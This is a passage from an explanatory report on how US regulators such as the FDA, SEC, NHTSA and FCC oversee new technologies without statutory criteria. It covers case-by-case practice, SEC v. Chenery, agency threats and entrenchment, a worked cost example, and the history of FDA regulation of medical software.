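# How regulators learn to oversee novel technology when statutes give no criteria

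## What can an agency do when its statute sets no test for a new technology?

In the United States, Congress leaves most daily regulation to agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical products companies may sell, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the markets for shares and bonds, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for cars. Their statutes set goals, such as safety or fair dealing, but mostly leave each agency to work out how to tell whether a product meets them. For familiar products, agencies usually settled this long ago in detailed regulations. A new technology has no such regulations yet, so officials have to judge software that recommends a treatment, or a car with no driver, before anyone has agreed how to measure whether it is safe.

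Agencies often start by approving one product, settling with the maker of another, granting an exemption, answering a letter or publishing advice, rather than by writing a regulation. Firms and their lawyers infer from this case-by-case practice what the agency will want next time. Over the years, some of these inferences become oversight doctrine, the working rules that officials and firms treat as settled whatever their legal form. This has happened to some extent with medical software, algorithmic trading and automated driving. The process began for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, in June 2026, when the US government started deciding their release case by case.

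### What "no criteria" means

The complaint that a law has no criteria can describe three rather different legal positions.

In the mildest case, the statute plainly covers the new product but sets a goal without saying how to measure it. Automated cars are an example. The U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle as a vehicle "driven or drawn by mechanical power" and made mainly for public roads. This definition doesn't require a human driver, so it covers driverless cars. NHTSA must protect the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents", but Congress did not say how many crashes per million miles are reasonable, or whether to compare automated cars with an average driver or a good one.

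Trading by algorithm is also trading, so the securities laws cover it. Here Congress left even more open. The U.S. Code forbids "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in buying or selling securities, but only where it breaks rules that the SEC thinks "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". ("Device" here means a trick, not a machine.)

Medical software is a harder case because Congress wrote the standard for older products, and people disagree about whether it covers software. The test is as open-ended as the others, since the U.S. Code requires "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness" of a device. But it applies only to devices, and the statutory definition, which FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces, starts with instruments, apparatus, implements, machines and contrivances intended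 for diagnosis or treatment. A pacemaker obviously fits that definition, but it is less clear that a program that suggests a diagnosis does. Congress settled part of the question in December 2016, when it took certain software functions out of the definition, and the FDA changed its regulations to match in 2021. Software that only stores or displays laboratory results, without interpreting them, is now excluded, and the remaining dispute is over borderline cases.

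Finally, there may be no statute for the product at all, in which case the agency cannot order anyone to do anything about it. It can study the product, ask questions, publish advice and hint at what it would like. It can also try to use a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, but then it again faces a dispute over whether that statute covers the product.

### The tools, from most to least binding

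An agency with statutory authority can act in many ways. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates because agencies differ widely.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Usual time | Who may comment | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule | Everyone within its terms, and the agency | One year to many | Anyone | Anyone it injures |
| Order in a single case | The named party | Months for a product review, years for a contested case | The parties, seldom outsiders | The party, sometimes an injured rival |
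| Settlement | The firm that signs, and the agency | Months to years, counting the investigation | Usually nobody, though a few agencies ask the public | Almost nobody, since the firm waives appeal |
| Exemption | The holder, through its conditions | Months to years | Depends on the statute | A refused applicant, sometimes injured outsiders |
| Interpretive or no-action letter | Often nobody, sometimes the agency | Weeks to months | Usually only the requester | Rarely anyone |
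| Guidance | Officially nobody | Weeks to years | Nobody under the general statute, though agencies often ask | Someone who can show that it binds in effect |
| Pilot programme | Volunteers, while they take part | Months to set up, often years to run | Nobody by right | Rarely anyone |
| Demand for information | The recipient, who must answer | Weeks to months | Usually nobody, though broad surveys need public notice | The recipient |
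| Public threat | Nobody | Days | Nobody | In practice nobody |

A legislative rule is a regulation with the force of law, and agencies make one through a procedure called notice and comment. Under the U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act*, the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, citing its legal authority and giving either the text of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone may then send in data and arguments. The agency has to consider them, explain the basis and purpose of the final rule, and normally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Rulemaking is slow mostly because it takes time to gather evidence, estimate costs, and answer the comments well enough to survive a lawsuit.

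Some statutes add to an agency's burden. Under the U.S. Code, a vehicle safety standard must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", and it normally cannot take effect until 180 days after NHTSA issues it. To write an objective standard for automated driving, NHTSA needs a test that would give two engineers the same result, not just a requirement that the software drive carefully. For a new technology, that test may not exist yet.

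Congress also made exceptions to the procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2016) lists four: guidance and internal housekeeping; exemptions in other statutes; certain subjects, such as military affairs, foreign affairs and government contracts; and "good cause", where the agency finds notice and comment impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. For new technology, the exception for guidance probably matters most.

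An order decides a single case, for example by clearing a device, refusing a plan or imposing a penalty. Only the named party has to obey it, but the agency usually gives reasons, which everyone else reads. When an agency penalises a firm for conduct that no earlier rule addressed, critics call this regulation by enforcement. Many such cases end in a settlement in which the firm accepts conditions and gives up its appeal, so no court examines the agency's reading of the law. An exemption instead lets a named firm or product depart from a rule that would otherwise apply, usually on conditions. The U.S. Code's vehicle safety chapter, *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022), lists separate sections for general and special exemptions.

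Letters are the most confusing tool because their effect varies by agency. Shalini Bhargava Ray, a law professor who interviewed more than 30 officials and company representatives, describes the differences in The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*. In an SEC no-action letter, staff write that they will not recommend enforcement, but the letter gives only one division's view and is no defense if the Commission later sues. A tax ruling protects only the taxpayer who asked for it. A Department of Labor opinion letter on overtime pay protects any employer in a similar situation who relies on it in good faith. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Individualized Guidance* (2024) urges agencies to state in each letter who may rely on it, publish letters of wider interest, and periodically review them for matters that deserve a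 general rule. The Conference only advises other agencies, so they don't have to follow these recommendations.

An agency can issue guidance, which goes to everyone at once. Guidance includes policy statements, which say how an agency means to use its discretion, and interpretive rules, which say how it reads the law. Policy statements are not supposed to bind anyone. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) reports that it is less settled whether interpretive rules may do so, and gives estimates that an agency's guidance can run to twenty, forty or even two hundred times the pages of its regulations. Firms often feel heavy pressure to follow guidance even when it isn't binding. Congress has tried to limit this pressure in vehicle safety. Since 2015, the U.S. Code has barred the Department of Transportation from bringing an enforcement action, or signing a consent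 order, merely because a company departed from the department's vehicle safety guidelines.

In a pilot programme, a few volunteer firms work under special arrangements while the agency monitors the results. A demand for information is compulsory, so in that respect it has more force than guidance. It is low in the table because the firm's answer does not change the product's legal position.

A public threat is a warning, perhaps in a speech, that the agency will act unless an industry changes its ways. Most lawyers see this as a sign that something has gone wrong with the proper procedures. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends it only when an industry is changing so fast that the facts are unclear, and concedes that informality is much harder to justify once the industry matures. Brito (2014) replies that such threats are completely unenforceable, and that agencies often use informal methods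 to escape White House review. Wu's condition fits new technology, but the agency making the threat decides for itself whether the industry is still uncertain enough.

### SEC v. Chenery

An agency that can write a general rule does not always have to do so before it holds a firm to a new standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in 1947 in *SEC v. Chenery*, a case about the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company.

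A 1935 statute required the company to get the SEC's approval to reorganise. While the SEC was reviewing its plans, the company's officers and directors bought about 7.5% of its preferred stock on the open market. The plan then pending would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The managers admitted that they were buying to protect their position. They had hidden nothing and defrauded nobody, and no statute, regulation or court decision forbade the purchases. The SEC nevertheless refused to let them convert the shares, and required them to hand the stock back for roughly what they had paid.

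In 1943 the Court rejected that order because the SEC had based it on principles of fairness that it attributed to earlier court decisions, and those decisions did not go so far. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result on different grounds. It reasoned that managers who trade during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest, so the plan failed the statute's own open-ended standards, such as "fair and equitable". The Court upheld the second order by five votes to two.

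Justice Frank Murphy wrote that an agency should fill the gaps in a statute "as much as possible" through rules for the future, but he gave three reasons for not making this an absolute duty. The agency may meet a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may have too little experience of the problem to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule, or the problem may be so specialised and varied that no general rule could cover it. The choice between a rule and an individual order therefore lies mainly with the agency. The managers were being held to a standard announced after they had bought their shares, but every first case on a new point has that effect, and the Court weighed it against the harm of allowing a result contrary to the statute.

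All three reasons apply fairly well to a new technology, which helps explain why the case matters so much here. But the case did not give agencies unlimited discretion. Courts judge an order only on the grounds the agency gave for it, so the agency has to state those grounds clearly, and later decisions have added other limits.

Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissented sharply. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the agency had never faced. This seems a little unfair, since the SEC knew a great deal about utility reorganisations, if not about this feature of them. Jackson's other objection is harder to answer. The SEC had declined to announce a general ban on such purchases, saying that a fixed rule might itself be unfair. It could therefore take the shares from one set of managers and overlook the next, which Jackson called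 a "power to decide without law". Managers could learn little from the decision except that buying was risky.

### One app, four tools

A company might build an app that recommends a dose of a blood-thinning drug to hospital doctors, based on the patient's age, weight, other medicines and latest blood test. The company would want to know whether it needs the FDA's permission to sell the app.

A company can submit a 513(g) request to the FDA for a formal determination of whether its app is a medical device and how it is classified. The answer covers only that app, as the company described it. A competitor with a slightly different app might never see the FDA's letter, and could not safely rely on it anyway. The letter is therefore useful as precedent mostly to the company that asked and to the officials who remember it.

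The FDA could instead deal with all such apps through guidance, and to some extent it has. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the 2016 exclusion for software that supports medical decisions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes what changed from the 2022 version. Software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options used to count as a device. The FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the requirements that apply on paper, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of these is that the doctor can check the basis of the recommendation. So the dosing app may well be free to go on sale. But the company has to decide for itself whether only one dose is appropriate, and it has no FDA decision about its own app. The FDA made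 the change without asking for public comment and, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, can still withdraw its discretion later.

If the company wants something firmer than guidance, or its app falls outside the guidance because it is meant for patients and not doctors, it could apply for a De Novo order, the FDA's route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The order decides a single case, and the FDA publishes it with a summary of its reasons. The app also becomes a possible predicate, a lawfully sold device to which later companies can compare their own products to get them cleared. This precedent is durable, and the first applicant's design and evidence do much to shape it, while competitors who would have argued for a different test take no part in the decision.

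If the FDA made a legislative rule, hospitals, patients and rival companies could comment on it before it took effect. The rule could set a performance standard for dosing software, such as a maximum rate of dangerous recommendations on a fixed set of cases. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to first publish a notice of proposed rulemaking, with a justified finding that the standard is necessary for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Any company harmed by the standard could challenge it in court. Once in force, the standard would bind the FDA and every maker of dosing software, including those with products already on the market. If it turned out to measure the wrong thing, the FDA would have to go through notice and comment again to change it.

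## Why learn from cases instead of writing a rule first?

An agency that writes a rule for a new technology early may put the wrong test into law and need years to change it. If it waits until it understands the technology, any harm from it continues, and the industry may become powerful enough to block the rule. Defenders of informal, case-by-case action say it avoids both problems. That depends mostly on whether such action restrains the industry while the agency is learning, and on how much the agency learns from it.

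### Threats and the rule of law

Wu defends the threat, the weakest of an agency's informal tools. Brito quotes his argument at length in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* before attacking it. Wu thinks that an agency facing a new industry otherwise has two bad options. It can make law based on poorly developed facts, which will probably last a long time, or it can leave the industry alone while firms settle their business models and habits with nobody representing the public. By making a threat, the agency can tell firms what it wants without fixing it in law. It can usually retract the threat if it proves mistaken, and a firm that disagrees can ignore the threat and see what happens.

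One of Wu's main examples comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting networks. In 2004 its chairman, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications they chose. The next year, although it had made no rule on the subject, the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had any authority in the matter.

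Brito replies that Wu has left out the obvious option of investigating first. An agency can hold workshops, open a formal inquiry, or begin a rulemaking and stop if it finds no need for one. The FCC opened an inquiry in 2007 and could have done so in 2004 instead of making the threat. This is true, but an inquiry doesn't restrain anyone while it runs. For the industry, this is much the same as waiting, so Wu's worry about the formative years remains.

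Brito's stronger argument is that an official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. It responds to Wu, who cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather all the scattered knowledge it would need to plan an economy, and concludes that agencies should avoid specific rules in a changing industry. Wu can answer that a mistaken threat does less damage than a mistaken rule. Brito responds that agencies will then make more mistakes, and the total damage may be just as large.

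A single threat can also do considerable damage. An FDA warning letter is not legally binding, but in some cases the FDA has advised government buyers not to deal with the company until it has addressed the complaint. If the company sues, the FDA argues that it is too early for a court to hear the case. Brito's longest example is the maker of Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy, which he says went out of business because of threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But children had been swallowing the magnets and suffering intestinal blockages, so the example is better evidence that threats do damage than that the agency was wrong to worry.

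Brito's deepest objection is that threats violate the rule of law, which for Hayek meant that government acts by rules it has fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can plan. This seems right about threats, but it applies less well to approvals and orders, which rest on a statute, usually come with reasons, and can be challenged in court. A firm may still find it hard to predict the next order from the last one. However, the Supreme Court accepted in *Chenery* that an agency may have too little experience with a problem to write a rule about it.

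### The FCC and the FDA

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, accepts threats only as a short step towards binding law. The danger is that an agency takes a tentative position because it doesn't yet know enough, everyone gets used to it, and it becomes a weak default that lasts until a tragedy or other massive failure revives interest in regulation. Cortez's example is the FDA, which took an informal approach to computerised medical devices about 25 years earlier and let it become outdated during a revolution in computing. Cortez thinks other agencies should copy the FCC, which also began with threats but soon turned them into binding rules and enforcement.

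The FCC's later history makes it a rather awkward model. In 2005 it adopted a policy statement based on Powell's freedoms, and in 2008 it found that the cable company Comcast had violated the statement by secretly slowing file sharing. As Brito recounts, a federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2010 because the statute gave the FCC no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The FCC then made similar rules through notice and comment, but Verizon challenged them, and the same court struck down the most important ones in January 2014. The FCC adopted stronger rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

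The FCC did roughly what Cortez recommends and still ended up without a lasting rule. That doesn't refute Cortez, because the problem was the statute, not the timing. But it suggests why agencies stay informal for so long. A binding rule invites a lawsuit over whether the agency has any authority at all, which an agency with doubtful authority may prefer to avoid. Cortez's advice to move quickly to binding rules is easier to follow where a statute plainly covers the technology, as the vehicle safety laws cover driverless cars.

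Cortez also thinks agencies needn't be so tentative at first. If they fear regulating too early, they can experiment with the timing of a rule, for example by making it expire on a fixed date. The FDA has since become more willing to experiment. *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* (Cortez, 2019) describes its attempts to examine products less before they go on sale and more afterward, and to review firms instead of individual products.

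### What happens while an agency waits

The case against waiting is mainly political. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) points out that the slow steps of rulemaking all require facts that nobody has about a new technology, and that firms can add to the delay by flooding the agency with comments. So the agency postpones the rule, at a time when the industry may be a few start-ups with no lobbyists. By the time the agency has its facts, those firms have grown, hired workers and formed a trade association that can block the rule, which Wansley calls entrenchment.

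The public can become attached to a technology as well. The United States had only about five million mobile phone subscribers in 1990. If scientists had found then that phones caused cancer (there is no good evidence that they do), the government could probably have restricted them. Restricting them now would be far harder, even if phone companies never lobbied against it. Wansley points out that a vivid early accident can also turn people against a technology whose benefits outweigh its risks.

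Waiting does not produce especially good information either. Firms hold much of the relevant data and have reason to hide the unfavourable part. Even when the facts become public, nobody has run a controlled comparison, so it is hard to tell what caused the outcome.

Wansley proposes that Congress let agencies run such comparisons. An agency would first show that a technology plausibly creates a significant risk, meaning that the theory of harm is consistent with existing evidence. It would then consult the affected parties and design randomised experiments with the technology and with possible safeguards. If necessary, it could impose a temporary moratorium on use outside the experiments, to protect the public and stop the industry from becoming entrenched. Courts would check that the risk was plausible and that the agency had kept the restrictions limited. When the experiments ended, the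 agency would have to either begin an ordinary rulemaking or lift the moratorium.

The moratorium could itself do harm by keeping a safer product off the market. Automated cars, for example, might turn out to be much safer than human drivers. Wansley criticises strict precaution because it gives no clear answer when a product both causes and prevents harm, but a moratorium raises the same difficulty for as long as it lasts. Wansley concedes that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, would take too long for harms that stay hidden for decades, and can't settle disagreements about values. The full scheme would also need a new statute, which Wansley thought Congress was very unlikely to pass.

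The evidence for entrenchment is fairly thin. Wansley says the claim can't be proved in the abstract, and relies on two examples, e-cigarettes and fracking (extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock), plus suggestive evidence about automated vehicles. E-cigarettes had a large industry and millions of users by May 2016, but the FDA was still able to extend its tobacco rules to them. It then left many products on sale for years, though, while it put off reviewing them.

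Entrenched firms may even favor regulation. Lemley and Wansley (2024) argue in *Coopting Disruption* that the largest technology companies seek regulation that makes it harder for start-ups to compete with them. If so, an agency that waits too long could find plenty of political support for the wrong rule.

### Rules that collect evidence

An agency could also write a rule early and include a way to correct it. Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty* (2020), call this regulation as a discovery process and illustrate it with an example from the economist Israel Kirzner. A city can time its traffic lights as well as possible and then leave them alone, or it can reset them every morning to fit the previous day's traffic. If the city resets them, the lights may work badly at first, but it can use each day's delays to improve the timing.

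The simplest such rule follows a known measure. For example, companies planning a merger must notify the US government only if the deal exceeds a certain size, which is indexed to inflation. This works only if lawmakers already know what will change. When they don't, they can write a law around a hypothesis. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress bet that competition was possible in parts of the telephone network long regarded as a natural monopoly, without knowing which parts. The Act encouraged rivals to enter in stages and provided for lifting the old restrictions wherever they succeeded. Hurwitz and Manne admire the design but say its success is debatable.

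An agency can also suspend a rule to see what happens. In October 2000, before the presidential election, the FCC suspended two rules for 60 days. Both required broadcasters to offer airtime for replies. One covered political candidates whom a station had opposed in an editorial, and the other covered people whose integrity had been attacked on air. Broadcasters had said that the rules discouraged them from discussing politics. The FCC asked stations to report how many editorials they ran and how many complaints they received.

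A week later a federal appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal the rules. The court had already told the FCC to justify them, and did not accept an experiment instead. The experiment probably wouldn't have proved much, because broadcasters wanted the rules repealed and knew that a burst of editorials would help their case. Hurwitz and Manne recognise that if firms know which result will change a rule, they can try to produce it. A rule that keeps changing may also discourage investment and leave firms without fair notice of what it requires.

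A more basic obstacle is that a self-correcting rule has to measure something, and a meaningful test may not exist yet for a technology such as automated driving. Studying individual cases may be the best way to find one.

### When does practice become learning?

An agency can decide many cases without learning from them. Sabel and Simon (2017), in *Democratic Experimentalism*, describe the practices that learning also requires, drawing on organisations such as Toyota and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Staff there follow rules, but they are supposed to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They must report the departure, which triggers a review, and if the reviewers agree, the organisation rewrites the rule. After an accident or a near miss, investigators look beyond the immediate cause for a flaw in the whole system. Colleagues ask each other to explain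 individual decisions. Managers compare the results of units that use different methods, and periodically reconsider the measures they use and even the goals.

Suppose the FDA reviewed ten apps that recommend doses of a blood thinner. If it cleared each one after private talks and filed the papers away, it would lose what its reviewers had learned when they left. To learn from the apps, it would have to record why it accepted a 2% rate of dangerous recommendations in one app and rejected it in another, collect the same injury figures for each app from hospitals or companies, and set a date for reconsidering the 2% limit. Then, if the apps with the lowest error rates didn't have the fewest injuries, officials could see that the error rate was the wrong thing to measure.

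Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, similarly see guidance as a provisional rule open to revision. They recommend "measured action", in which each step gives the agency information for the next. One of their examples is requiring companies to report failures and side effects after a product goes on sale. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has argued that some decisions under uncertainty are no better than coin flips, so judges should mostly defer to the agency. Kessler and Sabel answer that judges can still ask why the agency lacks the information it needs, and what it has done to get it.

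This is harder for a regulator than for Toyota, which can order two factories to try different methods and report the results. A regulator deals with rival companies that keep their data secret and may sue. Sabel and Simon extend their model to agencies and the firms they regulate, but warn that organisations can adopt its procedures without really wanting to change, and get only paperwork and meetings. Kessler and Sabel add Parrillo's worry that officials may revise guidance too freely, to favour certain firms, or apply it so rigidly that it works as a rule nobody had a chance to comment on.

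### An illustrative calculation

The choice depends on the danger of entrenchment, as this example with made-up numbers shows. Let *q* be the chance that the industry becomes entrenched if the agency just waits.

- **A rule now** has an expected loss of 50, because the agency may well choose a bad test and be slow to replace it.
- **Waiting** costs 20 while the agency gathers facts, plus another 80 if the industry becomes entrenched. The expected loss is 20 + 80*q*.
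- **Case-by-case action** costs 25, a little more than waiting, because it takes up officials' time and leaves firms uncertain. But suppose it halves the chance of entrenchment. The expected loss is then 25 + 40*q*.

Case-by-case action is better than waiting when 25 + 40*q* < 20 + 80*q*, so *q* must be above 0.125. It is better than writing a rule now when 25 + 40*q* < 50, so *q* must be below 0.625. Case-by-case action is therefore the best of the three options when *q* is between 0.125 and 0.625.

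| Expected loss | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Waiting | 28 | 44 | 60 | 76 |
| Cases, if they halve entrenchment | 29 | 37 | 45 | 53 |
| Cases, if they don't affect entrenchment | 33 | 49 | 65 | 81 |

These results depend on the assumption that informal practice halves the chance of entrenchment. If it doesn't reduce that chance at all, as in the last row, its expected loss is 25 + 80*q*, which is always 5 more than the loss from waiting. The agency should then wait if *q* is below 0.375 and write a rule if it is higher. With these numbers, informal practice has to cut the chance of entrenchment by more than a sixth to be the best choice at any value of *q*.

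Researchers could test this assumption by comparing technologies that an agency handled early through cases with similar ones that it left alone. They would check whether the agency managed to make a binding rule once the evidence supported one, and how much lobbying had weakened the rule by then. The comparison would be imperfect because agencies may step in early exactly where the industry is weak.

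The example also assumes that informal practice eventually leads to something better. Cortez objects that it may not. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the practice calcifies, with an extra loss of 40. This adds 10 to the expected loss of case-by-case action, just enough to eliminate its advantage at every value of *q*. The relevant evidence would be how often agencies revise their informal policies and how many become rules.

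The extra cost of handling cases might also be much more than 5 if decisions come too slowly. Democracy's *Fewer Faster Smarter* gives the example of a delivery drone that Amazon wanted to test. By the time the Federal Aviation Administration granted an exemption, the design was obsolete, and an Amazon executive told Congress that the company was already testing better ones abroad. Comparing how long an agency takes to decide each case with how often new versions of the product come out would show how common it is for decisions to come too late.

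An early rule looks better if the agency can correct it easily. If an expiry date or a built-in review reduced the rule's expected loss from 50 to 35, case-by-case action would be the best choice only when *q* is between 0.125 and 0.25. Data on how long agencies have taken to amend past rules would help show whether such a reduction is realistic.

The same calculation can include Wansley's moratorium. If it prevented entrenchment entirely but caused a loss of 40, mostly in forgone benefits, it would be better than case-by-case action whenever *q* was above 0.375. The loss could be far greater for a technology that might save many lives, and the experiments themselves would be the best way to find out.

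## How did the FDA come to regulate medical software?

When Congress gave the FDA general power over medical devices in 1976, hardly any doctors used a computer to treat patients. Until then, a company could usually sell a new device without first showing that it was safe. Congress passed the new law, the Medical Device Amendments, largely in response to the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women in the early 1970s.

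The law defines a device with a list of instruments and machines that ends with any "similar or related article". The FDA relies on this phrase to cover programs that run on an ordinary computer or phone. Whether a program counts as a device depends mostly on the maker's intention, which the FDA judges mainly from labels and advertising. A spreadsheet, for example, becomes a device if a company sells it for calculating insulin doses.

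Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages, only have to follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA and labelling the product honestly. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet special controls, which may be particular tests, warnings or performance standards. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, support life or may carry an unreasonable risk, and they normally need full approval. But a new type of device starts in Class III automatically, even if it seems fairly harmless, so most makers of new software try to get it out of Class III.

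### Three routes to market

Companies usually avoid premarket approval by taking the 510(k) route, named after the section of the law that requires them to notify the FDA before they sell a device. The company picks a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own product has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, the company has little more to prove. If the technology differs, FDA officials decide whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. If it does, the company has to take another route. Otherwise the company submits test results showing that its product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate, and the FDA clears it.

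In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take under a plan set by their doctor. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the predicate, or existing device used for comparison, was an older insulin program, d-Nav. The two had the same intended use and kinds of users, and differed mainly in the insulin products they supported. The company supplied software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but no clinical trial.

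Both programs belong to a category called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which the FDA created for devices that calculate how well a patient's lungs should work. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes the regulation for this category as sparse. The regulation covers calculators that use empirical equations and lacks the detailed special controls found in newer categories.

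Each comparison in such a chain may be reasonable, but many small differences can add up to a product very unlike anything the FDA has examined thoroughly. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) route could not assure safety and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the route. Later evidence on recalls and clinical testing is relevant to whether that was the right decision.

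If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate, a company can request a De Novo classification. It has to show, usually with its own data, that general and special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it moves the product into Class I or II and writes a definition of the new type of device, along with any special controls that every maker of that type must meet. The FDA adds them to the Code of Federal Regulations without notice and comment, so a decision about one company's product works rather like a rule for later makers of that type.

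The FDA made such a decision in April 2018 for IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and needs no doctor to interpret the result. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without. The special controls require later makers to supply clinical performance data, test whether people can use the program properly, and have a protocol for judging which technical changes could significantly affect safety. In 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, by comparison with IDx-DR, so its maker did not have to argue again that software may make this diagnosis without a doctor.

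The category for software that alerts specialists to urgent scans also began with a 2018 De Novo decision on a stroke program. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* counts nine more products of that type in a single update to the FDA's list of AI devices.

Full approval, known as premarket approval, is the most demanding route. The company must prove that its own product is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials, and the FDA also inspects the company's manufacturing. Competitors generally can't use the approved device as a predicate, so they must produce their own proof.

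Very little AI software takes the De Novo route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo. The two De Novo decisions created categories for neurological classification and for assessing burns, so two applicants and their reviewers set the starting point for everyone else in those areas.

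### Therac-25 and the first software policy

The most notorious software failure in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It had entered the US market as the equivalent of earlier machines. The Therac-25 could either aim a weak electron beam at the patient or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. In several of the six known accidents between 1985 and 1987, it fired the strong beam without the target in place, giving the patient a massive overdose. At least three patients died in the six accidents.

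In one Therac-25 accident in Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made during that time. The patient received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, computer scientists who published the standard investigation in 1993, found the same error in the software of an older model, the Therac-20, where it had done no harm because separate hardware stopped the beam. The manufacturer had removed much of this protection from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

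The older software seemed to have a good safety record, but much of that record was due to the hardware. This is a serious problem for comparison with a predicate. The FDA also had little experience reviewing code. In 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it, then found that the company had very little documentation of how it had specified and tested the software.

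In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on computer products, which it revised in 1989. The agency planned not to actively oversee general-purpose software, or software that let a competent person intervene before it affected a patient. A program that suggested a diagnosis to a doctor might therefore be exempt from active oversight, while one that controlled a radiation beam would not. Companies used this workable distinction for years, although the FDA never finalized the policy.

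The FDA withdrew the draft in 2005, saying that software had become too varied and complex for the draft to cover. Cortez's criticism of this informal approach seems fair, since the draft lasted about 15 years after its revision and no general policy immediately replaced it. But a binding rule from 1989 would have relied on the same idea of competent human intervention and would have been harder to withdraw. Reviewing the draft regularly might have helped more than making it binding.

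Working rules can also stay in use after the documents they come from are replaced. In 2005 the FDA issued guidance on what software companies should submit for review, which sorted products by "level of concern". In 2023 it replaced that guidance with a version that dropped the levels. Yet the FDA summary for UpDoc, written more than two years later, cites the 2005 version and treats the app as having a "major level of concern".

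### Phone apps and the 2016 law

In 2011 the FDA issued a legislative rule reclassifying programs that transfer, store or display data from medical devices, moving them from Class III to Class I. By 2015 the agency had decided that even the Class I requirements were unnecessary for these programs, and it announced through guidance that it would not enforce them.

The FDA also used guidance for phone apps, after consulting the public on a draft. Its 2013 policy covered three groups:

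- **Not devices:** apps such as medical dictionaries and programs for a doctor's billing.
- **Possible devices that the FDA would leave alone:** low-risk apps, such as those that help people with asthma record their inhaler use.
- **Devices that the FDA would regulate:** apps that turn a phone into a medical instrument, control another device, or analyse a patient's data to recommend a particular treatment.

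An app that recorded heart rhythms through electrodes attached to a phone belonged in the last group, because its failure could do the same harm as that of an ordinary heart monitor. The policy gave developers a long list of examples, which probably helped them more than the definition of a device. But apps in the middle group went unregulated only through enforcement discretion, meaning that the FDA chose not to enforce its requirements and could reverse that choice.

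Congress gave some of these companies a firmer answer in the 21st Century Cures Act, the source of the 2016 exclusions. Besides software that only stores or displays data, the Act excluded software for office administration, general wellness and patient records. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps doctors and other health professionals decide what to do for a patient. This last exclusion is the most difficult because the software must meet four criteria:

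1. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
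4. It must let the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Under the first criterion, software that reads X-rays remains a device even if its results are clearly explained. The fourth criterion returns to an idea from the draft policies of the 1980s, that a program is less dangerous if a competent person can check it. Congress also let the FDA resume oversight of some excluded software that is likely to have serious health consequences, but only after notice and comment.

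### Three versions of the decision support guidance

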